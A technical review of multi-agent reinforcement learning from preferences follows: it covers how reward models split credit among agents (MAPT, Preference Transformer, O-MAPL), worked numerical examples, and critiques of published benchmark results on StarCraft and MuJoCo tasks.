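Suppose the judge prefers recording A, and the model gave that answer probability $P$. The loss is $-\log P$, and its derivatives with respect to the individual outputs are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat r_i^A(t)} = -(1-P), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat r_i^B(t)} = +(1-P).$$

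Neither expression depends on the agent or the step, so the label pushes every output in A up by the same amount and every output in B down by the same amount. The outputs for robot 2's idle minutes in A get the same upward push as those for robot 1's five deliveries.

But the outputs come from networks, so the update changes the networks' parameters. In the opening example, robot 1 carries five boxes and robot 2 carries one in A, and each carries two in B. If each robot's reward is a weight times its number of boxes, and both weights start at 0.6, the totals are 3.6 for A and 2.4 for B, and $P$ is 0.77. The update is proportional to $0.23 \times (5-2) = 0.69$ for robot 1's weight and $0.23 \times (1-2) = -0.23$ for robot 2's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.67 and 0.58. The update lowers the value of robot 2's boxes even though the judge preferred the recording with more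 boxes.

Other pairs will correct a single bad update by pushing robot 2's weight back up, provided the two robots' behaviour varies separately across the dataset.

Using one network for all the agents avoids the problem in this example. The update to the single weight is proportional to $0.23 \times (6-4) = 0.46$, and the weight rises to 0.65. Kou and colleagues write their scoring function this way, as $\rho(o, a)$ with no index for the agent. A shared network also works when the robots always work in step, because the data only have to determine one weight. It assumes that the same observation and action deserve the same reward whichever agent is responsible. That is reasonable for two identical robots, but for a team with different roles it is reasonable only if the observation reveals the role. Mu and colleagues, who designed their method for such teams, fit an independent model to each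 agent.

Some models average the outputs instead of adding them. Kou and colleagues' plain network averages over both agents and steps. With two robots and 50 steps, the outputs must then differ by 1.2 on average between the recordings to give log-odds of 1.2. If the model adds the 100 outputs, an average difference of 0.012 is enough. Averaging instead of adding changes the scale of the rewards but not how the model divides the credit.

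### Reward uniformity

Noise in training can easily hide a difference of 0.012 per output. *Reward uniformity* is the tendency of simple models to give nearly equal rewards to different actions, even ones that differ a lot in value. In *Decoding Global Preferences*, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) name it as one of the two problems their model is meant to relieve, along with the complicated interaction between agents.

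The clearest example of uniform rewards comes from a single robot arm closing a box. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* plots the rewards from a plain network over a segment, and the line is almost flat while the true reward varies. The loss pushes the totals of two trajectories apart with strength $1-P$, which is 0.5 when the totals are equal, 0.23 when the preferred one is higher by 1.2 and 0.007 when it is higher by 5. The paper is right to attribute the flat line to this weakening push, but overstates the effect by saying that the push stops once the preferred trajectory has the higher total. A model that adds 100 outputs can reach a difference of 5 by making each one 0.05 higher in the better recording, and after that the loss provides almost no training signal for distinguishing the steps that mattered.

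A flat reward can do more harm when episodes vary in length. Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the overall level of the reward. That level doesn't matter in a task that always lasts 50 steps, but it does in a battle that ends when one side is dead. There, a flat positive reward favours soldiers who stay alive by avoiding the fight, and a flat negative reward favours soldiers who die quickly.

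Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, add a mean-squared-error penalty along the time axis to make the rewards more uniform, and they say that it improves reward learning. This conflicts less with Zhu and colleagues' complaint about uniformity than it seems to, because smoothing robot 1's reward over neighbouring steps still allows it to be higher than robot 2's throughout. Uniformity between the robots is more damaging because it removes the distinction that separate outputs are meant to make.

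### Attention over time

Zhu and colleagues' Multi-Agent Preference Transformer (MAPT) extends the single-agent model that Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Preference Transformer*. That model drops the standard assumptions that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action and that the judge weighs every step equally. People who watch a video remember what came before, and a few striking moments can decide their verdict.

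The Preference Transformer turns each state and each action in a segment of $H$ steps into a vector, called an embedding, which gives $2H$ vectors. It adds a code to each vector for its position in the segment, using the same code for the state and action of a given step. The vectors then pass through a transformer, a network in which each vector draws on the others through *attention*, a weighted average whose weights depend on how well the vectors match. The attention is *causal*, which means that step $t$ can draw only on steps up to $t$. The result is one vector per step that summarises the history up to that step.

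From each summary, a last layer computes three things: a reward $\hat r_t$, which is a single number, and two vectors called the query $\mathbf{q}_t$ and the key $\mathbf{k}_t$. The queries and keys determine how much each step counts:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{e^{\langle \mathbf{q}_i, \mathbf{k}_t \rangle}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\langle \mathbf{q}_i, \mathbf{k}_{t'} \rangle}}, \qquad \hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t.$$

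The weights are positive and add up to 1. This last layer isn't causal, so the weight of an early step can depend on what happened later. The weighted total replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry model, and training uses the usual cross-entropy loss.

With labels from real people, the design worked well on some tasks. In mazes crossed by a simulated four-legged robot, agents averaged 49 points with the transformer's reward, 20 with a plain network's and 59 with the true task reward. In simulated locomotion, the three averages were 84, 62 and 84. On robot-arm tasks, the transformer barely beat the plain network, at 75 against 73. A larger model can also do worse when labels are few. In the search-based credit experiments with 100 comparisons, the Preference Transformer had a success rate of 0% on a sweeping task, compared with 40% for a plain network. On a similar task, the transformer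 did better, at 46% against 32%.

### MAPT: attention over agents as well

Zhu and colleagues describe MAPT as a cascade of transformers, in which the output of one is the input of the next, so that the model can capture dependencies over time and between agents. In Kou and colleagues' account, it scores a joint segment with a weighted sum over both. If $\rho_{i,t}$ is the score for agent $i$ at step $t$, the total is

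$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, \rho_{i,t}.$$

For two robots and 50 steps, the model turns each of the 100 observation-action pairs into an embedding. Causal attention over time summarizes what each robot has seen and done so far, and attention across agents relates the robots' summaries to each other. The model can then produce 100 scores, one per robot and step. Pooling these across the robots and weighting the steps gives a final number, which is the only output used in the Bradley-Terry loss.

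A sum of separate networks can't reproduce the effect of attention across agents. For the heavy box that moves only if both robots lift, an additive model had to give each robot's lifting a fixed value. With attention, the score for robot 1's lifting can depend on whether robot 2 is lifting too, so the model can exactly represent the true reward, which is 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise.

Zhu and colleagues report that MAPT substantially improves performance on cooperative tasks and learns a reward that closely resembles the one experts defined. A year later, Kou and colleagues treated it as the main model to improve on, so it is a reasonable starting point for judging this line of work.

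### Do the weights measure contribution?

The loss fits only the pooled value, and many different sets of per-agent outputs produce the same pooled value. Training therefore does not ensure that an agent's output measures its contribution, although the output is easy to interpret that way.

Attention across agents lets the model represent teamwork, but it also removes one of the safeguards against crediting the wrong agent, the restriction of each output to that agent's own observation and action. In MAPT, the output for robot 1 can depend on everything robot 2 did, so it might be high because of robot 2's work.

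The weights also affect which outputs get trained. With weights in the total, the derivative for one output in the preferred recording becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \rho_{i,t}} = -(1-P)\, w_i\, w_t,$$

if we hold the weights fixed. Suppose that robot 1 starts with a weight of 0.9 and robot 2 with 0.1, for no better reason than the random initial parameters. Each label then pushes robot 1's scores nine times as hard. Robot 1's scores become informative sooner, and that gives the model a reason to keep its weight high. Training can correct a bad start if the data contain enough pairs in which only robot 2 changed, but with few such pairs the accident may last.

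The loss fits a weighted sum of rewards, but when Kim and colleagues train an agent, they use $\hat r_t$ as the reward for step $t$ and leave out the weight $w_t$. Suppose three steps have rewards of 1, 4 and 2 and weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The weighted total is 1.55. If the middle reward were 0 instead of 4, the total would be 1.47, which would hardly change any predicted preference. But the unweighted sum, which the agent tries to maximise, would fall from 7 to 3. The largest reward in the segment is therefore the one with the least evidence behind it. A team model that dropped its agent weights in the same way would have this problem between agents too, because an agent with a tiny weight could receive almost any reward.

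The search-based credit work found that weights fitted only to preferences between whole trajectories are hard to interpret, even with one agent. On the box-closing task, the Preference Transformer's rewards varied more than the plain network's, but they still differed substantially from the true reward.

The best evidence that attention can pick out the useful agents comes from Kou and colleagues. They built teams in which some agents had a better policy than others, so they knew which agents deserved more weight. They converted each agent's score into a share of the team's total weight and compared it with an equal share, $1/n$. A plain network and an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, gave many of the poor agents more than an equal share. The Preference Transformer did reasonably well on the two maps they examined, and MAPT did better. But all four models had also learned from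 labels that directly marked which individual agents had done better, so the comparison shows that the transformers can make good use of individual labels, not what they would have learned from team preferences alone.

### The reward on MMM2

Kou and colleagues also checked how well MAPT recovers the team's reward, separately from how it divides that reward among agents. They plotted its predicted reward against the true reward on MMM2, one of the hardest maps in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each soldier is an agent. They concluded that MAPT fails to reconstruct the true reward, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues reported.

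Part of the mismatch is harmless. The true rewards in the plot lie between 0 and 1 and the vertical axis for the predictions runs from about −2 to 6, but multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best. Putting the steps in the wrong order would matter, but Kou and colleagues show the plot without a rank correlation or another measure of this. They were also arguing for a rival method. Their datasets are unusually hard for a model of team preferences, too, because they deliberately put good and bad agents on the same team. So MAPT may well have recovered the reward on Zhu and colleagues' tasks and failed on this one. I put more weight on the failure, since real recordings of teams with uneven members will often look like Kou and colleagues' data.

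A more useful check is how well a team plays after training on the learned reward. Kou and colleagues tried this on twelve maps with two datasets each. They kept the training algorithm the same (ICQ, which learns from recorded data without playing new games) and changed only the reward. For comparison, they also trained agents simply to copy the recorded behaviour, which requires no reward. Averaging their results over the 24 datasets gives:

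| Reward used in training | Average return | Datasets where it beat copying |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8.9 | 23 |
| Preference Transformer | 5.5 | 12 |
| LSTM | 4.9 | 10 |
| MAPT | 4.6 | 10 |
| Plain network | 1.4 | 1 |
| None (copying) | 5.3 | – |

The plain network's result is very poor, which fits the concern about uniform rewards in battles of variable length, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation. MAPT does far better, but on average no better than ignoring the labels and copying the data. Its results also vary widely between maps. On a map with ten marines against eleven, it scored 9.7 and 10.1 on the two datasets, slightly above the 8.9 and 9.0 obtained with the true reward. On a map with two kinds of soldier, it scored 0.5 on both datasets, while the Preference Transformer scored 6.9 and 12.5. Over all 24 datasets, the Preference Transformer, which takes a simple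 average over agents, had the higher return on 12, and MAPT, which uses attention, had the higher return on 10, with two ties. These results give little support to the idea that the problem was a failure to model the agents' interactions.

Small gaps in this table mean little. Several entries, including the scores for copying, are identical on two different maps, even in their error margins, which looks like a mistake in preparing the results. On another map, all four learned rewards gave exactly the same return. The gap between the true reward and every learned one is too large for such a mistake to explain, and it remained even though the reward models had the extra individual labels.

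On MMM2, MAPT reconstructed the reward poorly, but training on the reconstruction still gave a return of 6.1 on the lower-quality dataset, close to the 6.4 from the true reward. On the better dataset, MAPT's reward gave 5.8 and the true reward gave 9.1. A reward that is wrong in many places can still train a team adequately when the data contain little good play to learn from, so neither a scatter plot nor a single return is enough to judge the reward.

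Both of these checks evaluate only the team's total reward. Even a perfect match with the expert reward on every step would not show whether the model divides that total correctly among the agents.

### Training each agent on its own reward

The methods in that comparison combine their outputs into one reward for the whole team, so any errors in how they split it among agents stay inside the model. Other methods give each agent its individual reward. This idea is older than preference learning for teams. *LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) learned an *intrinsic reward* for each agent, an additional reward that the algorithm creates to guide that agent's training. The environment supplied a numerical team reward, and the algorithm adjusted the intrinsic rewards to increase it. If an agent's intrinsic reward encouraged something useless, this would eventually be visible in the team reward.

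Ju, Han and colleagues (2025) brought individual rewards to the preference setting in *Learning graph based individual intrinsic reward for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They found that a single global reward learned from preferences often carries too little information to learn the best policies, so they use graph structures to learn a reward function for each agent as additional guidance. The agents can be nodes and the relations between them edges, so a robot's reward can depend on the teammate in its aisle and ignore one at the other end of the warehouse. A model that uses attention across agents instead has to learn from the comparisons which teammates matter.

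Ju and colleagues report that their method outperforms learning one global reward. This supports giving agents additional guidance, but not necessarily the method's particular division of credit. A useful control would give every agent the average of all the individual rewards. If the team did just as well, the benefit would come from the richer signal rather than from knowing which agent earned the reward. Du and colleagues could also use the team reward to detect bad individual rewards. The preference setting lacks this check because the team reward is itself estimated from the same comparisons.

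Mu and colleagues keep the additive structure but fit each agent's output to the labels from that agent's own judge. They combine the individual rewards into a team reward with a *monotonic* function, meaning that raising an agent's reward never lowers the team's. In practice, they add the rewards and use a regularisation mechanism.

Adding the rewards again requires a common scale, which separate labels don't provide. Suppose robot 1's teacher prefers the recording with one more box 88% of the time, and robot 2's teacher, who is less attentive, does so 73% of the time. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these rates gives a weight of 2 per box for robot 1 and 1 per box for robot 2. Robot 1's boxes then count twice as much in the sum, although the only difference is how carefully the teachers watched. With scripted teachers that never make mistakes, the labels don't determine the scale at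 all, and it depends on regularisation and on how long each model trains.

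## Learning factored value functions directly from team preferences

O-MAPL, the one-stage method from Bui and colleagues, fits the team's value function directly to the judge's comparisons and builds that function from one part per agent. But each agent learns from a single team-level number instead of from its own part, and much of the credit assignment therefore depends on the recorded trajectories.

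### Values that agents can maximise separately

The *action value* $Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the future reward a team can expect after taking joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. An agent can't just pick the joint action with the highest value, because it sees only part of the state and doesn't control its teammates. The search would also be enormous, because ten agents with 16 actions each have about a trillion joint actions.

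Value decomposition gives each agent a local value $q_i(o_i, a_i)$, which depends only on that agent's own observation and action, and requires that

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} q_1(o_1, a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} q_n(o_n, a_n)\Big).$$

This requirement is called *local-global consistency*. If every agent picks the action with its highest local value, the resulting joint action is the best one for the team.

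Value-decomposition networks (VDN) meet the requirement by adding up the local values, since a sum is largest when each term is largest. QMIX uses a more flexible mixing network. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_{\text{mix}}(q_1, \dots, q_n; s), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial q_i} \geq 0.$$

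The second condition makes the mixing monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's local value never lowers the team's value, so consistency still holds. A second network, called a *hypernetwork*, computes the mixing network's weights from the state, so an agent's local value can affect the team's value more in some states than in others.

Monotonic mixing can represent the heavy box that needs both robots, because the mixing network can keep the team value low unless both local values are high. It can't represent an aisle with room for one robot if neither robot sees the other. Entering is good for the team when the other robot waits and bad when it enters too, so no fixed ranking of entering and waiting is right in both cases.

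Consistency also depends only on how each agent's local values rank its actions. Multiplying all of robot 1's local values by ten doesn't change which of them is highest, so a consistent decomposition can still give badly wrong estimates of how much each robot contributed.

### Turning a value function back into a reward

The Bradley-Terry model compares total rewards, but O-MAPL learns values. To connect the two, Bui and colleagues extend Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), a single-agent method by Hejna and Sadigh. O-MAPL works offline, from a fixed set of recordings, so its goal includes a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour $\mu_{\text{tot}}$:

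$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left( r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{a}_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{a}_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right].$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the team closer to what it did in the recordings. Under this goal, the value of a state is a soft maximum of the action values, and the best policy follows directly from the two:

$$V_{\text{tot}}(s) = \beta \log \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a})/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \mu_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) - V_{\text{tot}}(s))/\beta}.$$

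Suppose the recordings contain two joint actions equally often, with values of 3 and 1, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $V_{\text{tot}}$ is 2.43, which lies between the average of 2 and the maximum of 3, and the best policy takes the better action 88% of the time. With a smaller $\beta$, $V_{\text{tot}}$ would move towards 3 and the policy would almost always choose the better action.

The Bellman equation states that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging it gives the reward:

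$$r(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{\text{tot}}(s')\big].$$

The *inverse soft Bellman relation* gives the reward as the value of an action minus the discounted expected value of the next state. If the action has a value of 5.0, the next state has a value of 4.0 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the reward is $5.0 - 0.99 \times 4.0 = 1.04$. For a given environment, $\beta$ and recorded behaviour, value functions and reward functions correspond one-to-one, so learning $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is another way of learning the reward.

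O-MAPL puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model in place of the reward. The total for recording A becomes

$$\hat R(A) = \sum_t \Big[ Q_{\text{tot}}(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) - \gamma\, V_{\text{tot}}(s_{t+1}) \Big],$$

and training adjusts the value functions to make the judge's answers more probable. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, this total would equal

$$V_{\text{tot}}(s_0) - V_{\text{tot}}(s_T) + \sum_t \big[ Q_{\text{tot}}(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) - V_{\text{tot}}(s_t) \big].$$

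The reward collected over a trajectory is the value at the start, minus the value remaining at the end, plus the total amount by which the joint actions were better than usual. The starting value cancels when comparing two trajectories that begin in the same state.

The practical version uses the next state that actually occurred instead of averaging over all possible next states. This distorts the rewards in highly random environments. If a wheel slips and the next state is worth 3.0 instead of 4.0, the implied reward for the same action rises from 1.04 to 2.03.

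Bui and colleagues also add a regulariser, $\phi(x) = x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, to the log-likelihood for each implied reward $x$, which stops the rewards from growing without limit. Its maximum is at $x = 1$, so it pulls rewards towards 1 rather than 0, which may introduce a mild bias towards longer battles.

### Linear mixing and its guarantees

O-MAPL combines the local values with a single linear layer:

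$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i w_i^q\, q_i(o_i, a_i) + b_q, \qquad V_{\text{tot}}(s) = \sum_i w_i^v\, v_i(o_i) + b_v,$$

where the weights can't be negative. VDN is the special case in which every weight is 1 and the offsets $b_q$ and $b_v$ are 0.

The two functions have to fit together, because $V_{\text{tot}}$ must be the soft maximum of $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Computing that maximum directly would require a sum over every joint action. Bui and colleagues instead borrow a loss from Extreme Q-Learning, another single-agent method:

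$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{(s, \mathbf{a}) \sim \mu_{\text{tot}}}\left[ e^{(Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}})/\beta} - \frac{Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}}}{\beta} - 1 \right].$$

For a single state, setting the derivative with respect to $V_{\text{tot}}$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{(Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}] = 1$, and solving for $V_{\text{tot}}$ gives the soft maximum. Computing the expectation requires only the joint actions in the recordings.

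Each round of training therefore has three updates. The first fits the local $q_i$ and the mixing weights to the judge's answers. The second adjusts the local $v_i$ to reduce $\mathcal{J}$. The third improves the agents' policies.

According to Proposition 4.1, the preference objective is concave in the local action values and in the mixing weights, and $\mathcal{J}$ is convex in the local state values. A concave objective has no inferior peaks where training could get stuck. The proof requires linear mixing and local values that training can set freely. In practice, neural networks produce the local values and a hypernetwork produces the weights, so the objective isn't concave in the parameters being trained. The proof also handles the values and the weights separately. Because the objective contains their product, it needn't be concave in both together. Training also alternates between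 two different objectives, so good behaviour in each one doesn't prove that the whole procedure will converge.

Bui and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that this guarantees unique convergence for the local values. A concave objective can have more than one maximizer, and this one does because, as with per-agent rewards, moving value from one agent to another can leave the team's total, and therefore the objective, unchanged.

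According to Proposition 4.2, these properties fail with a mixing network of two or more layers. For $\mathcal{J}$, the proof is a counterexample with one agent and a curved activation function. For the preference objective, the only argument is that one term has the wrong curvature. Training can still succeed without the guarantee, since most deep networks train successfully on objectives that aren't convex.

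The practical algorithm also departs from the simple formula because its hypernetwork, as Bui and colleagues write it, computes the weights and offset for $Q_{\text{tot}}$ from the joint action as well as the observations. The offset alone could then represent any team value, even if every $q_i$ were zero. This makes the method more expressive than a true linear sum, but the local values then don't have to contain any information about the agents. It also removes the guarantee that each agent's best local action is best for the team, because changing an action changes the weights and offset too.

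### One cloning weight for the whole team

O-MAPL doesn't use the local values directly to choose actions. It trains each agent by *weighted behaviour cloning*, which means imitating the recorded actions but giving more weight to the better ones. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s, \mathbf{a}) \sim \mu_{\text{tot}}}\left[ e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) - V_{\text{tot}}(s))/\beta}\, \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \right].$$

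The exponential has no agent index $i$, so all agents get the same weight at a given step. Suppose robot 1 delivers a box while robot 2 stands still, and the joint action is 1.2 better than usual. With $\beta = 1$, both robots imitate their own actions at that step with a weight of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3.

According to Theorem 4.3, the policies trained this way are consistent with the team's goal. When the agents act separately, the team's policy is a product of individual policies. Its logarithm is a sum, so the team's cloning objective splits into one term per agent, and maximising each term maximises the whole. The result holds for any mixing network, linear or not, as long as each agent finds its best policy. But the theorem is about how well the policies imitate the weighted recordings, not how much reward they earn.

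Theorem 4.4 gives a formula for each agent's policy. It requires linear mixing and recordings in which the agents acted independently. Bui and colleagues' formula contains a correction term, $\eta/\Delta$, which they say depends on the other agents' value functions and supports credit assignment. By their own definitions, however, $\Delta$ is $\eta$ times a sum that involves only agent $i$, so $\eta$ cancels. What remains is

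$$\pi_i^*(a_i \mid o_i) = \frac{\mu_i(a_i \mid o_i)\, e^{w_i^q q_i(o_i, a_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{a_i'} \mu_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, e^{w_i^q q_i(o_i, a_i')/\beta}},$$

which contains nothing about the teammates. Under these assumptions, cloning with the shared weight gives each agent exactly the policy that its own local values recommend. The teammates' contributions are noise, and they average out.

The averaging depends on the agents having acted independently, as a calculation with two robots shows. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and robot 1 contributes a factor of 1.8 to the shared weight when it carries a box and 0.2 when it stands still. Robot 2 contributes 1.6 or 0.4. The shared weight is the product of the two factors. Now take two sets of recordings, in both of which each robot carries a box half the time. In one set the robots act independently, and in the other they usually take turns:

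| What happens at a step | Shared weight | Share of steps, independent | Share of steps, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both carry | 2.88 | 25% | 5% |
| Only robot 1 carries | 0.72 | 25% | 45% |
| Only robot 2 carries | 0.32 | 25% | 45% |
| Neither carries | 0.08 | 25% | 5% |

If robot 2 can't see what robot 1 is doing, weighted cloning on the independent recordings raises the share of steps at which robot 2 carries a box from 50% to 80%, which is correct given its factors of 1.6 and 0.4. On the recordings with turns, the same method lowers the share slightly, to 47%, because robot 2 was usually idle while its more valuable teammate was working. The share should rise, since robot 2's work always adds value. The team values are correct in this example, so the error comes entirely from the shared weight. Theorem 4.3 still holds, since these policies best imitate the weighted recordings.

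It would help if robot 2 could see whether robot 1 is about to carry a box. Cloning on the same recordings would then raise robot 2's share of work from 10% to 31% when robot 1 is working, and from 90% to 97% when robot 1 is idle. The shared weight therefore works best when the agents acted independently or can see what their teammates are doing; otherwise, an agent needs its own advantage.

### What the comparisons contained

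Bui and colleagues made their own preference datasets because no human-labelled ones existed for teams. They used 1,000 pairs of trajectories for each of three tasks in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where several agents control different parts of one simulated robot, and 2,000 pairs for each of 19 StarCraft tasks. Four of the StarCraft tasks come from the original benchmark, SMACv1, and 15 come from SMACv2, which randomises unit types and starting positions.

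Bui and colleagues drew trajectories from datasets of different quality, such as poor, medium and expert. The rule-based label marks the trajectory from the better dataset as preferred, so a trajectory in which an expert team loses is still preferred to one in which a medium team wins.

For the StarCraft tasks, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, also judged each pair. The prompt listed every unit's health at the end of each battle, the number of deaths on each side and the number of steps. The model was instructed to prefer battles in which allied units stayed healthy and enemies lost health, and shorter battles when the outcomes were similar. Labelling all 38,000 pairs cost $42.53, or about a tenth of a cent per pair. These labels contain almost no information about what each unit did. For example, a unit that hid in a corner appears as a healthy survivor, which counts as a good result under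 the prompt.

Four other methods learned from the same comparisons:

- *Behaviour cloning* imitates the preferred trajectories.
- *Independent IPL* runs the single-agent method separately for each agent, with no team value.
- *SL-MARL* first fits a reward model and then trains the team with OMIGA, an offline multi-agent algorithm.
- *IPL-VDN* is like O-MAPL but adds the local values with unit weights.

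Averaging the published win rates over the 19 StarCraft tasks gives:

| Method | Rule-based labels (%) | GPT-4o labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent IPL | 22.8 | 26.6 |
| SL-MARL | 24.4 | 29.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 25.8 | 29.9 |
| IPL-VDN | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| O-MAPL | 35.1 | 38.5 |

The largest gain comes from having a team value. Moving from independent learning to a plain sum adds 9.7 percentage points with the rule-based labels, and learning the weights adds another 2.6. The two-stage method does no better than imitation on average. On *corridor*, a hard SMACv1 map, SL-MARL won 49.0% of its battles and behaviour cloning won 89.3%.

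Every method did better with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule-based ones. Bui and colleagues take this as a sign of the potential of language models. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o's prompt includes the outcome of each battle, which is close to what the win rate measures, while the rule-based labels don't depend on it. Even behaviour cloning, which uses the labels only to decide what to imitate, gained 4 points. A short program that compared the final health totals might have done as well, but the experiments don't include one.

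Bui and colleagues also found that the rewards implied by the learned values separate preferred trajectories from rejected ones. On *2c_vs_64zg*, in which two large walking machines fight 64 small, fast enemies, the average total was 9.25 for preferred trajectories and −8.36 for rejected ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap implies odds of about 44 million to one in favor of the preferred trajectory. The model fits the team labels by a wide margin, but this check covers only the totals.

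*MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025), a follow-up work, uses these implied rewards to sort trajectories of unknown quality. GPT-4o labels some pairs of trajectories, O-MAPL learns from the labels, and the trajectories with the highest implied total rewards become the expert examples for an imitation algorithm. This use of O-MAPL also needs only the team total.

### Learned weights against unit weights

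IPL-VDN is the most useful comparison for credit assignment because it differs from O-MAPL mainly in the mixing. The win rates that Bui and colleagues published at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, include these four tasks:

| Task | Unit weights, rule-based labels | Learned weights, rule-based labels | Unit weights, GPT-4o labels | Learned weights, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 71.1 ± 22.0 | 74.4 ± 24.7 | 77.0 ± 21.3 | 79.5 ± 19.6 |
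| corridor | 93.9 ± 11.6 | 93.2 ± 13.5 | 94.5 ± 12.5 | 94.5 ± 11.2 |
| Protoss 10_vs_11 | 22.3 ± 21.0 | 30.7 ± 19.8 | 27.3 ± 24.7 | 34.4 ± 24.8 |
| Zerg 20_vs_23 | 12.5 ± 15.3 | 18.8 ± 18.5 | 16.4 ± 19.9 | 16.0 ± 19.4 |

The spreads probably don't measure variation between training runs, although Bui and colleagues describe them as standard deviations across four runs. The numbers fit a calculation in which the win rates come from 512 battles and the spread is between groups of four battles. For example, independent IPL scored 0.2 ± 2.2 on one map, which is exactly what one win in 512 battles would give. Win rates over four battles vary widely even if the policy never changes, so the large spreads don't necessarily make the differences meaningless.

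If that reading is right, chance in the battles alone gives a standard error of about 2.8 points for the difference on *2c_vs_64zg*, so the 3.3-point lead could easily be due to chance. The 0.7-point difference on *corridor*, in favour of unit weights, is also well within chance. The 8.4-point lead on Protoss 10_vs_11, in which ten units fight eleven, is about three standard errors, and with the GPT-4o labels the lead is 7.1 points. The 6.3-point lead on Zerg 20_vs_23 disappears with the other labels. These comparisons don't account for differences between training runs, which are hard to estimate from four runs.

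Learning the weights probably helps a little on most tasks and a lot on a few, though the results are more convincing together than individually. With rule-based labels, learned weights did better on 16 of the 19 tasks, worse on two and equally well on one. With GPT-4o labels, they did better on 17, worse on one and equally well on one. The average leads were 2.6 and 2.9 points, respectively. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the average return rose from 847 to 1,114 on a hopping robot, but only by about 2% on the other two.

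It's less clear that O-MAPL's mixing network helps by assigning credit better. The network also has an offset and varies with the situation, so it can fit team values that a plain sum can't. A useful control would keep the hypernetwork but give all agents equal weight at each step. If that version did as well as O-MAPL, the gain would have come from the extra flexibility rather than from learning which agents matter more.

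### Linear or non-linear mixing

Bui and colleagues prefer linear mixing because of the convexity results and because a two-layer mixing network overfitted limited offline data in their earlier experiments with a method called ComaDICE. They didn't test a two-layer version of O-MAPL.

Lee and colleagues begin their case for non-linear mixing with a two-step game in which one agent first chooses between a safe state, which pays 7, and a risky state, which pays up to 8. Suppose the risky state pays 8 if both agents choose the second of two actions, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best additive fit to these four payoffs, weighted equally, predicts 6.5 for the best combination, so a team that relies on it will choose the safe state and miss the higher reward. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, VDN underestimated the risky state in this way, while a non-linear mixing network found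 the best solution.

Lee and colleagues agree that non-linear mixing has been unstable offline, and they investigate why. When they trained on expert recordings of a simulated ant controlled by two agents, the values from a monotonic mixing network grew exponentially, while those from VDN and from separate critics stayed bounded. They attribute the growth to the mixing network amplifying errors in the local values, which then enter the targets for the next update and are amplified again. Their mathematical condition for this is that the discount factor times the norm of the mixing network's gradient exceeds 1. That can't be the whole explanation, because VDN was stable even though it meets the same condition. It adds the two agents' values, and the gradient of that sum has a norm of 1.41.

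The proposed remedy, *scale-invariant value normalisation*, is simple. For each batch of data, it computes the mean $\mu_Q$ of the team values and their average absolute distance from the mean, $\sigma_Q$. It then normalises both the prediction and its target $y$ before comparing them:

$$\left( \frac{Q_{\text{tot}} - \mu_Q}{\sigma_Q} - \frac{y - \mu_Q}{\sigma_Q} \right)^2 = \frac{(Q_{\text{tot}} - y)^2}{\sigma_Q^2}.$$

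If the values in a batch are 90, 100 and 110, then $\sigma_Q$ is 6.7, and an error of 5 counts as 0.75. Multiplying all the values and errors by ten leaves the loss the same, so growing values no longer produce growing updates. Training treats $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ as constants, so the correction changes the size of each update but not the solution that training moves toward. On the ant task, the correction kept the values stable, and the team's performance became comparable to that of the experts in the recordings.

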